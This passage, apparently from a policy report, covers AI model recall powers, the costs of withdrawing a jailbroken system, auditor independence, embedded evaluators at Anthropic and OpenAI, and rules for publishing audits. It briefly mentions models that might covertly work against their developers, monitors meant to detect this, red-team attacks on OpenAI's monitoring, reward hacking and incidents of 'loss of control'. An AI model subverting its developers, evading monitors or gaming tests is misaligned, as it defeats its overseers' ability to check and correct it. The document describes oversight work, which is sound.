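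Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Its enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026, about seven weeks after the order against Fable 5. The Commission can ask for measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Withdrawal is more drastic, but the article sets a vaguer test for it, requiring only that the request be necessary and appropriate. A provider that ignores the request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

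American law has more specific tests for cars and medical devices.

| Product | Who can order action | What the authority must find |
|---|---|---|
| AI system in the EU, Article 79 | National authority | A risk to health, safety or rights, and a breach of the Act |
| General-purpose model in the EU, Article 93 | European Commission | That the measure is necessary and appropriate |
| Car in the US | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | A defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk, or a breach of a safety standard |
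| Medical device in the US | Food and Drug Administration | A reasonable probability of serious harm to health or death |

A car recall usually means a free repair. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because of a problem with its driver-assistance system and fixed them with a software update while owners kept driving. Anthropic's new classifier resembled this kind of recall, while the shutdown was a much stronger measure. Before the American regulator can force a recall, it has to give the manufacturer its findings and a chance to respond.

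The Food and Drug Administration can order a company to stop distributing a medical device, but it must then offer a hearing before it can order a recall. It may not order a device removed from hospitals if removing it would endanger health more than leaving it in use.

The United States had no comparable recall law for AI models in June 2026, so the government used export controls, which are meant to keep technology away from foreign adversaries. Lutnick did not have to identify a defect in public or weigh the loss to users. Anthropic says it supports a government power to block unsafe releases if a law sets out a transparent and fair process.

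### What developers have promised

Developers' safety policies deal mainly with the decision to release a model. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires sufficient safeguards before the release of a model with High capability, the level below Critical. It also requires them during the development of a model with Critical capability. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules after the attack on Hugging Face.

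The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised that if a model crossed one of the company's danger thresholds and even stopgap measures could not control the risk, Anthropic would withdraw ("de-deploy") it and substitute a less capable one. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor, the new version dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. A company can therefore remove such a commitment before it has to honour it.

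After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models, notify officials of significant jailbreaks and share new safeguards for testing. It did not say how severe a jailbreak would have to be for the company to withdraw a model.

OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI says so publicly. The reasoning is based on marginal risk, the harm a system adds to what would happen anyway.

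### Extra harm against lost use

Marginal risk can guide the decision. Suppose a jailbreak of a popular AI system causes expected harm of $1 million a day beyond what attackers could do with other tools. Switching the system off would cost its users $3 million a day, even after they moved to the next-best system. Engineers need ten days to fix the jailbreak.

Patching the system while it stays in service takes ten days and causes $10 million in extra harm. Withdrawing it for those ten days costs $30 million in lost use, so keeping it in service is better. If the extra harm were $5 million a day, it would total $50 million, and withdrawal would be better.

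The developer may also have an option less drastic than withdrawal. Suppose she can immediately block the riskiest requests, which prevents 90% of the harm but costs legitimate users $0.5 million a day.

| Response | Ten-day cost if harm is $1 million a day | Ten-day cost if harm is $5 million a day |
|---|---|---|
| Patch in service | $10 million | $50 million |
| Withdraw | $30 million | $30 million |
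| Block the riskiest requests, then patch | $6 million | $10 million |

Blocking is the cheapest response in both cases. Withdrawal becomes cheaper only when the extra harm exceeds $25 million a day. At that level, blocking costs $0.5 million plus the 10% of harm it fails to prevent, which equals the $3 million cost of withdrawal (0.5 + 0.1 × 25 = 3). This assumes that the block prevents 90% of the harm, but attackers may find a way round it.

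If no such block is available, the choice depends on how likely the higher estimate is. Let *q* be the probability that the harm is $5 million a day rather than $1 million. The expected harm is then 1 + 4*q* million dollars a day, which exceeds the $3 million in lost use when *q* is greater than 50%. On average cost alone, withdrawal is therefore justified only if the $5 million estimate is more likely than not. Someone who wants to avoid the worst outcome would withdraw the system even at a lower *q*, because leaving it in use could cause $50 million in harm, compared with $30 million in lost use from withdrawing it.

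Finding out which estimate is right can matter more than deciding whether to keep the system on in the meantime. If *q* is 40%, patching in service has an expected cost of $26 million, against $30 million for withdrawal. Suppose a free one-day test reveals the true harm, and the developer then picks the better response for the other nine days. The expected cost falls to $18.8 million if the system stays on during the test and $19.2 million if it is off. The test saves about $7 million, while keeping the system on that day saves only $0.4 million.

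### Precaution and proof

Some people would withdraw a system whenever serious harm is plausible. The argument for this is strongest when the harm is rare but enormous. If a jailbreak creates a 1-in-1,000 chance each day of an attack that costs $10 billion, the expected harm is $10 million a day, more than three times the lost use in the example. By the 3/*n* rule, a month without an attack leaves open a daily chance of about 10%. Ruling out a chance of 1 in 1,000 would take more than eight years without an attack, so anyone who waits for victims before acting will usually act too late.

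People can imagine a $10 billion attack with almost any capable model. Anthropic argues that if a narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, companies could not release any new models. Withdrawal also harms people if defenders lose a tool that would have helped them repair a bank's or hospital's software. Anyone arguing for withdrawal as a precaution therefore has to show how the particular weakness would lead to the attack, and why attackers could not do the same with another model.

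Requiring proof of added harm is more reasonable if an experiment counts as proof. Thezvi's proposed test doesn't require anyone to be harmed and could probably produce a first result within days. Leaving the system on for those days still carries some risk. The developer has a reason to underestimate it, since withdrawal would cut its revenue and strangers bear most of the harm if the system stays on. An official has a reason to overestimate it, since officials are likely to be blamed for an attack but much less for the work that users could not do.

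A short suspension with a fixed end would limit both kinds of error. The government would need credible evidence of a route to serious harm before starting one, and a test result showing added harm before extending it. Under this rule, the government could still have taken Fable 5 offline on 12 June, but would have had to justify each further week.

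## Who audits, who pays, and who checks the auditor

The shoe shop chose its auditor, pays her, and can replace her with someone less thorough next year if she reports too many weaknesses. The shop also controls what she can see, so it can make her work easy or nearly impossible. Even an honest auditor in this position has a reason to word her findings gently.

### Money, access and time

An auditor of an AI developer depends on the company for access as well as money. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, but developers give it access to their models and free computing. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that these benefits give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. METR also works in a research centre that hosts some of the companies' employees, and some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at AI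 companies.

Such ties are hard to avoid in a field with only a few dozen organisations. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy and previously worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers.

The company can also decide how much time the auditor gets. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to evaluate GPT-6 Astra in five business days before its release and received four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit the time available. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms.

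Some companies also control what the auditor may publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as protection against blind spots. But when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report before publication, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top. Readers have no way to tell whether OpenAI removed anything important.

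### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator. State rules required the most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm that they hired and paid themselves.

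The experiment covered 473 plants. A random half stayed in the ordinary system. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not choose a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, set high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements, usually soon after the auditor's visit. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
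- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

The researchers also sent engineers to plants in the ordinary system to check the usual audits. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in their chimney smoke, while the engineers found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Some auditors probably made up plausible numbers without measuring anything, since plants often paid less than an honest measurement would have cost.

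Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement can't have come only from better auditors. The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely emissions vary between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish.

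The experiment tested the changes together, so it cannot separate their effects. It does show that licensing auditors isn't enough, because Gujarat already licensed its auditors and limited how many years in a row they could audit the same plant, yet false reports were still widespread under the ordinary system.

### From chimneys to AI models

The same incentive applies to AI audits. Suppose an auditor earns a profit of $200,000 a year from one developer and expects to keep the contract for five years only if her reports are favourable. A false favourable report is worth $1 million to her. If a second team repeats a share *b* of all audits and catches every false one, and being caught costs her *L*, her expected loss from lying is *bL*, so lying pays whenever *bL* is less than $1 million.

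If the second team repeats one audit in ten, *L* has to be more than $10 million, which could be more than a small auditing firm owns. Random assignment avoids this problem by reducing what the auditor gains from a false report. If her report has no effect on which developer she gets next year, a false report earns her almost nothing, so a small penalty is enough to deter her.

The measurements carry over less well to AI audits. A chimney's emissions have a legal limit in milligrams, and a second engineer can measure the same smoke with the same equipment. A second AI auditor could rerun the first auditor's prompts and reread a sample of the logs, but two honest teams may still disagree about whether a risk is "very low". The developer may also have replaced the model before the second auditor can test it.

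The AI auditor also needs much more help from the company. An engineer with a probe can measure smoke at the top of a chimney even if the plant's managers dislike him, but nobody can inspect an unreleased model unless the developer provides it. Even if a developer could no longer choose its auditor, it could still send her the wrong logs or delay her access until the release date. Rules for independence therefore have to cover the auditor's access as well as how she is appointed.

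Nobody has shown that AI auditors invent results as the Gujarat auditors did, and their published reviews often criticise the companies they audit. METR, for example, disagreed with parts of both of Anthropic's sabotage reports. Company pressure is more likely to affect what auditors agree to leave out, which back-checks of their published results would not catch.

Finally, the Gujarat plants had reason to fear their regulator. If nobody had acted on honest reports, the auditors might have become more truthful without the air getting any cleaner.

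### How much the auditors have to work with

METR is one of the best-funded independent evaluators. METR's *Updates* records commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which CNBC (2026) compares with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. However, CNBC also notes that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the developers it examines employ thousands. Private investors are moving into the field too. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds industry-specific tests, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million.

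Two METR employees and a third researcher reviewed the Hugging Face break-in for OpenAI, and METR said it accepted no payment. The team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Because there was so much material, the reviewers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged have worse judgement than human researchers. One reviewer, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Refusing payment made the review more independent, but the three reviewers still had too little time to read the evidence themselves.

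Small organisations are also targets for theft. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models in one, and probed METR's publicly accessible computers in the other. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but developers will cite such incidents when an auditor asks for more access.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that outside evaluators would work inside Anthropic with access similar to employees'. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon said his company would do the same.

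Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will evaluate and red-team Anthropic's models. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, but says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

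Accenture also makes money from Anthropic's products. In December 2025, the two companies announced a joint business group, training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff, and a new service for corporate technology chiefs. A serious weakness in Claude would hurt that business. On the day Anthropic announced the safety partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on embedded evaluators. They wanted evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the developers they examine, a condition Accenture appears not to meet.

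METR's arrangement is stronger. Since October, six of its employees have had Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

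Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information. Only METR has this degree of access. Anthropic is building a system with three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
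| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

SecureBio, in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic may give it more access and publication rights afterwards. A company that promotes auditors between tiers can reward the ones it likes, although nobody has accused Anthropic of doing so.

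These terms followed hard bargaining. A few days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they worried about trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently inside the largest banks. METR uses its own money, but it is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank cannot choose its inspectors or ask them to leave. Critics also ask whether METR is independent of Anthropic in particular. David Sacks has pointed to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, while METR says it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives.

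### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four organisations that would work with the company, each with its own tasks and terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI chooses which staff it may interview |
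| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one training run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour after training | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal signals of models, to monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it inside OpenAI, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. It will publish two reports.

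METR's task concerns reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model tries things and receives rewards for good results. METR can choose its own priorities within the selected training run and sample the model at several points. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring systems. It would build on work from October, when a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking those systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

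Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a first assessment lasting six weeks. Transluce staff will work on site and examine how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended. The two organisations hope to follow this with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, which would also cover how test results influence release decisions.

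**Goodfire**'s role is closer to consultancy than to auditing. It will help OpenAI find and correct faults during training and publish some of what it learns. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes this as much like contract work. The post also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

The strictest published rules cover conversations with employees. Apollo may talk freely only with employees OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Even then, Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

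Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can report the gap if it appears in the logs or if OpenAI confirms the engineer's account. If the logs don't show it and OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can't repeat what the engineer said, but it may report the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions.

OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo because of security risks, technical difficulty or intellectual property. It may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions.

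### Whether this is "employee-like access"

Altman promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says the November terms fall far short of that. She points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Staff discuss their work on Slack, so the messages may contain doubts that nobody has put into a formal document.

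OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, says the assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, this access can include source code, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

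Both descriptions can be accurate. Access to training checkpoints and source code is much more than most outside evaluators had at the start of 2026, and the assessments could find serious problems. But under the published terms, Apollo's team cannot simply ask OpenAI staff what went wrong last week, as an employee can. The critics are right that OpenAI has not yet delivered what Altman promised.

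thezvi welcomes the assessments but notes a further gap. None of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

### The October dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, while it was negotiating these contracts. A spokesperson told CNBC that they had violated the company's policies on accessing and handling sensitive information.

Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He also says that in his last week he saw auditors negotiating for small improvements in access that Altman's promise should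 already have given them.

OpenAI disputed this account. It said it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them, and it announced four the following month.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needs to know. Outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were fair without seeing the messages and the policy. Fair or not, the dismissals may discourage staff from speaking to assessors. An engineer who has noticed a problem and isn't sure what she may disclose now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute over sensitive information. A written rule protecting good-faith disclosures to named assessors would help, and OpenAI would lose little by adopting one if its account of the dismissals is right.

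### Possible remedies

A **pooled fund** would collect money from all developers and pay the auditors, so that no auditor depended on a single client. At $5 million a year for each company, which fits Brundage and colleagues' rough estimate for the third assurance level, a fund for six developers would need $30 million a year. That is a modest sum, less than half of what METR raised in six months. But if the developers ran the fund, they could cut off funding to an auditor they disliked.

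**Random assignment** would take the choice of auditor away from the company. It worked in Gujarat partly because many firms could do the same job. An AI auditor who specialises in biology cannot replace one who studies models' internal signals, and some auditors would have to recuse themselves because of personal ties. If four qualified auditors remained, a draw would still be fairer than letting the company choose, but the same people would keep meeting. Drawing at random from a separate list for each speciality would be a reasonable start.

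Cooling-off periods address a different temptation, which is for an auditor to go easy on a developer now in the hope of a job there next year. Under American law, if one of an accounting firm's auditors leaves to become, for example, finance chief of a company the firm audits, the firm can't audit that company for a year. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors also provide for cooling-off periods and the disclosure of conflicts of interest. A year seems more sensible than five, because few people know how to do this work and a long ban would keep some of them out.

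Accreditation can exclude incompetent auditors and give the public a list of accredited ones. It can also set minimum conditions, as AEF-1 does on a voluntary basis, so that an auditor can refuse a four-day evaluation without losing the job to a less careful competitor. The main argument against relying on accreditation alone is that licensed auditors in Gujarat still filed false reports.

A public overseer would inspect the auditors. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect accounting firms and punish bad audits. Companies fund the board through fees, but they still choose and pay their own auditors. An equivalent for AI could repeat a sample of the auditors' tests, read their working papers, and publish how often companies refused or delayed access. This arrangement would come closest to the back-checks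 in Gujarat.

**Government bodies** that audit AI systems, such as AISI and CAISI, do not need to win the next contract, and the state can give them legal powers to demand documents. California already has a similar power through the courts. Its attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what he called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand over messages that it would not show an assessor. But governments have their own interests, and the dispute over Fable 5 showed that officials can act on evidence they never publish. An agency that depends on companies' voluntary cooperation also has much the same problem with access as METR.

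These measures work best together. An auditor without access learns nothing even if her fee is guaranteed, and an auditor with full access may not report what she finds if she needs the company's next contract. For the near term, pooled payment and published access rules look like the best value because neither requires many new auditors. A public body should add back-checks once there are enough people to carry them out.

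### The White House accord, California and Congress

The accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 contains almost none of this. Under the one-page text, "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The signatories agreed to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. According to the Associated Press, they also agreed to internal controls and a board committee. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. CNBC notes that it was still unclear afterwards who would fund the evaluators, how much they would see and to whom they would report. OpenAI could therefore present its November programme as support for the accord, regardless of what Altman had promised separately.

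California went further in September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. The idea of verification organisations comes from Fathom, a policy non-profit. In its model, the government licenses private groups to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that without government oversight, auditors who depend on large developers for revenue could start "rubber-stamping stuff".

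The 2025 draft of AB 1405 required auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits required by state law, and gave the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. An early draft of SB 813 gave certified developers a defence in some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Such a defence would encourage companies to seek certification, but it would also give them more reason to choose a lenient verifier.

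Anthropic supported both bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them. Support from companies that the laws would affect may suggest that they expect little trouble from the rules, but it is not a reason to reject the laws. Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps towards independent verification, and Illinois has its own independence rules for auditors.

Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill, which Fathom helped to draft, would bring independent verification organisations into federal law. OpenAI has told one of the sponsors that it supports that provision. The bill had not become law by October, so no federal rule yet sets who may audit an AI developer or who must pay.

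## Whether audit results and certificates should be public

The shoe shop's auditor produced a full report, a redacted report and a certificate, and the shop has to decide who sees each one. If it published the full report, anyone could copy the courier story and try to collect £25. But customers who saw only the certificate would never learn that the story still works.

### Six things a company could publish

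People who argue about publishing an audit often have different documents in mind.

| What the company publishes | Who could use it, and for what | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that an audit took place | Journalists and officials, to see which companies have had none | Almost nothing |
| The certificate | Buyers, to check the version, standard and expiry date | Almost nothing |
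| A summary | Customers and investors, to learn the conclusion and the main weaknesses | That a kind of weakness exists |
| A redacted report | Researchers and other auditors, to judge the methods | Hints about how the safeguards work |
| The full report | Regulators, to check the company's claims and its redactions | Trade secrets and unrepaired weaknesses |
| The attack details | Other developers, to find the same weakness in their systems | A working attack |

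The fact that an audit took place is the easiest thing to publish and the easiest to misuse, because a company that failed can truthfully advertise that an independent firm audited it. Publishing an attack prompt can help a rival developer repair its system, but it can also help a criminal attack it. A company can partly avoid this conflict by giving different documents to different audiences. For example, it can publish the summary, give the full report to a regulator, and share the attack prompts only with the developers whose models they work on.

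### What Illinois will require

On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), California and New York already had similar safety and reporting rules, but neither requires a yearly independent audit.

The audit rule applies to large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The Act defines catastrophic risks as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only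 incidents in which the model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, a company must hire an auditor every year. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have experience of working with experts in the safety of large developers' models. The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published, but may require the auditor to work on its premises and forbid copying.

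The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also describe the auditor's methods and the information she reviewed, list the people who took part, and disclose their conflicts of interest.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must put a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It may remove what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information. Nobody outside the company has to approve the redactions.

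The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general also receive the redacted copy. They can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from freedom of information requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some, though the Act doesn't explain how.

Only the attorney general can enforce these rules. A developer that skips the audit or does not publish a compliant report faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. For a company with revenue just above the threshold, $3 million is about 0.6% of a year's revenue, so a developer with a very damaging report might prefer to pay the penalty rather than publish the report.

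### One section or the whole Act

Lawyers describe the scope of the Illinois audit differently. Levi and colleagues, of the law firm Skadden, write that the auditor checks compliance with "the Act's obligations". Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes an audit of "the Act's framework requirements".

The statute supports the narrower reading. Subsection (d) of Section 10 requires an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", and the list of what the report must contain repeats the words "this Section". The audit therefore covers Section 10. Besides the framework, that section requires developers to publish transparency reports with each new model and to send the state regular summaries of risks from models they use internally. It also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

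Section 10 does not cover three of the duties developers have: to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, to file a disclosure statement with the state, and not to punish employees who report dangers. A developer could therefore break all three and still receive a favourable audit.

The best argument for the wider reading is Section 17, which lets a developer satisfy the Act by complying with an equivalent federal law. That law must require audits of incident reporting, among other things, with requirements at least as strict as those in Illinois. The drafters may therefore have believed their own audit covered incident reporting. But Section 17 only sets a condition for accepting a substitute, and giving the Illinois auditor more to examine would require amending Section 10.

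The difference is smaller in practice than it looks. A company must describe in its framework how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and it must follow that framework. An auditor would therefore check whether staff followed the incident procedure and would probably notice if nobody had reported an incident to the state.

### Rules in Europe and China

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the Illinois audit with those under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. Article 37 of that Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor's opinion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the company has a month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations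 or explain why it won't.

Under Article 42, the company must publish the audit report and its response within three months of receiving the report. It may remove confidential information and anything whose publication would weaken its security, but it must send regulators the complete version with its reasons for the removals. This is better than the Illinois rule because an official can compare the two versions and see whether the removed information was secret or only embarrassing.

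The European independence rules are also more specific. An auditor may not sell related services to the platform in the year before or after the audit. Illinois forbids a "financial interest" but doesn't define the term, so it is unclear whether a consultancy such as Accenture, which has a joint business group with Anthropic, could audit its partner.

The EU's AI Act creates a public database of high-risk systems. Providers enter the system's name and purpose, whether it is still on the market, and a copy of any certificate from a notified body. Providers assess most Annex III systems themselves, so many entries will have no certificate. Police and border systems go into a section that the public cannot see.

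China's internet regulator publishes a list of the generative AI services that have completed its registration process, which includes a security assessment. The list had 302 entries at the end of 2024. It gives the name of the service or model, the company and the registration date, but no test results, so a reader can't tell whether a service gave unsafe answers to 1% of the test questions or to 9%.

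| | Illinois | Digital Services Act | AI Act database | China's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Covers** | Largest AI developers | Largest platforms and search engines | High-risk AI systems | Registered AI services |
| **Public sees** | Summary and redacted report | Redacted report and the company's response | Registration entry and any certificate | Name, company and date |
| **When** | Within 30 days of receipt | Within three months of receipt | Before the system goes on sale | After registration |
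| **Shows a bad result** | Yes | Yes | Recalled systems, but not refused certificates | No |

### What publication could achieve

Publishing audit results could help people choose between AI systems. A hospital that wants an AI assistant could compare the audits of two suppliers and pick the one with fewer serious findings. Patients could benefit without reading the reports themselves, just as many people benefit from car crash-test reports that few read. This works only if someone with time and expertise reads the reports and the reader has an alternative. A job applicant who finds a worrying audit of an employer's software may need the job and have to apply anyway.

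A company that must publish its weaknesses has a reason to repair them first. The shop's owner might have accepted occasional courier losses of £25, but she would probably fix the problem before telling every customer about it. But publication also gives her a reason to hire an auditor who won't find the courier story, or to exclude it from the audit. A rule requiring publication therefore also needs rules on the auditor's independence and the audit's scope.

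Publication would also let outsiders check the auditor. If a report gives the number of attempts, anyone can work out that a success rate of about 6% is still possible after 50 failed attempts. Readers of METR's 2025 review of Anthropic could see that it included only one staff interview. Redaction can prevent such checks by removing the evidence and leaving only the conclusion. An auditor can reduce this problem by confirming that the redactions were reasonable, as METR did.

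### What publication could damage

The most obvious danger of publishing a weakness is that attackers learn what to try. The standard practice in software security is to delay publication. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives the maker 90 days to repair a flaw. If the maker meets the deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the repair.

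Delaying publication suits AI systems on a developer's own servers quite well, and in one respect better, because the repair reaches every user at once. But the repair may be incomplete. After the shop's classifier learned to reject the manager story, the courier story still worked. Publishing the manager story as a solved problem at that point would have given readers a strong hint about what to try next. The developer should therefore retest with variants before the waiting period starts, and check whether the prompt also works on other companies' models.

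Delaying publication achieves much less for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't repair the copies people already have. The tester can still publish the type and severity of the weakness, and withhold the prompt that exploits it for as long as people use the model.

A fixed date also puts pressure on a developer that is reluctant to make repairs. If the deadline passes without a fix, the public can at least read the summary. Illinois allows a developer to redact a dangerous weakness but doesn't require it to restore the passage after the repair, only to keep the unredacted information for a number of years. It would be useful to add a date on which each security redaction expires.

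False reassurance is harder to prevent. The auditor in Illinois will judge whether a company followed a framework that the company wrote. If the framework promises only to consider outside testing before each release, a company that considers it and does none has complied, and a newspaper may still report that the company passed its safety audit. The usual remedy is to state the audit's scope prominently, which helps careful readers but does little for people who see only a headline. Keeping the results secret doesn't help much either, because the company can still mention the favourable conclusion.

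Some auditors would also write more gently if they expected journalists to read every sentence, and engineers might tell them less. But private reports can be too lenient as well. The auditors in Gujarat reported to a regulator, and many still filed false readings to keep their clients. Anthropic told METR about methodological problems in one of its experiments even though METR's review was going to be public. But that is one company on fairly good terms with its reviewer, and a less willing company might have kept quiet. A confidential annex for regulators would let engineers speak without their comments reaching the press.

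The last objection is that a full report could reveal trade secrets, such as how a company trains its models or what its classifiers detect. Readers can usually judge an audit without these details if they know what the auditor tested, how often, with what access and with what result, none of which would help a competitor much. But the company decides what counts as a secret, so an official should see the complete version.

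### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

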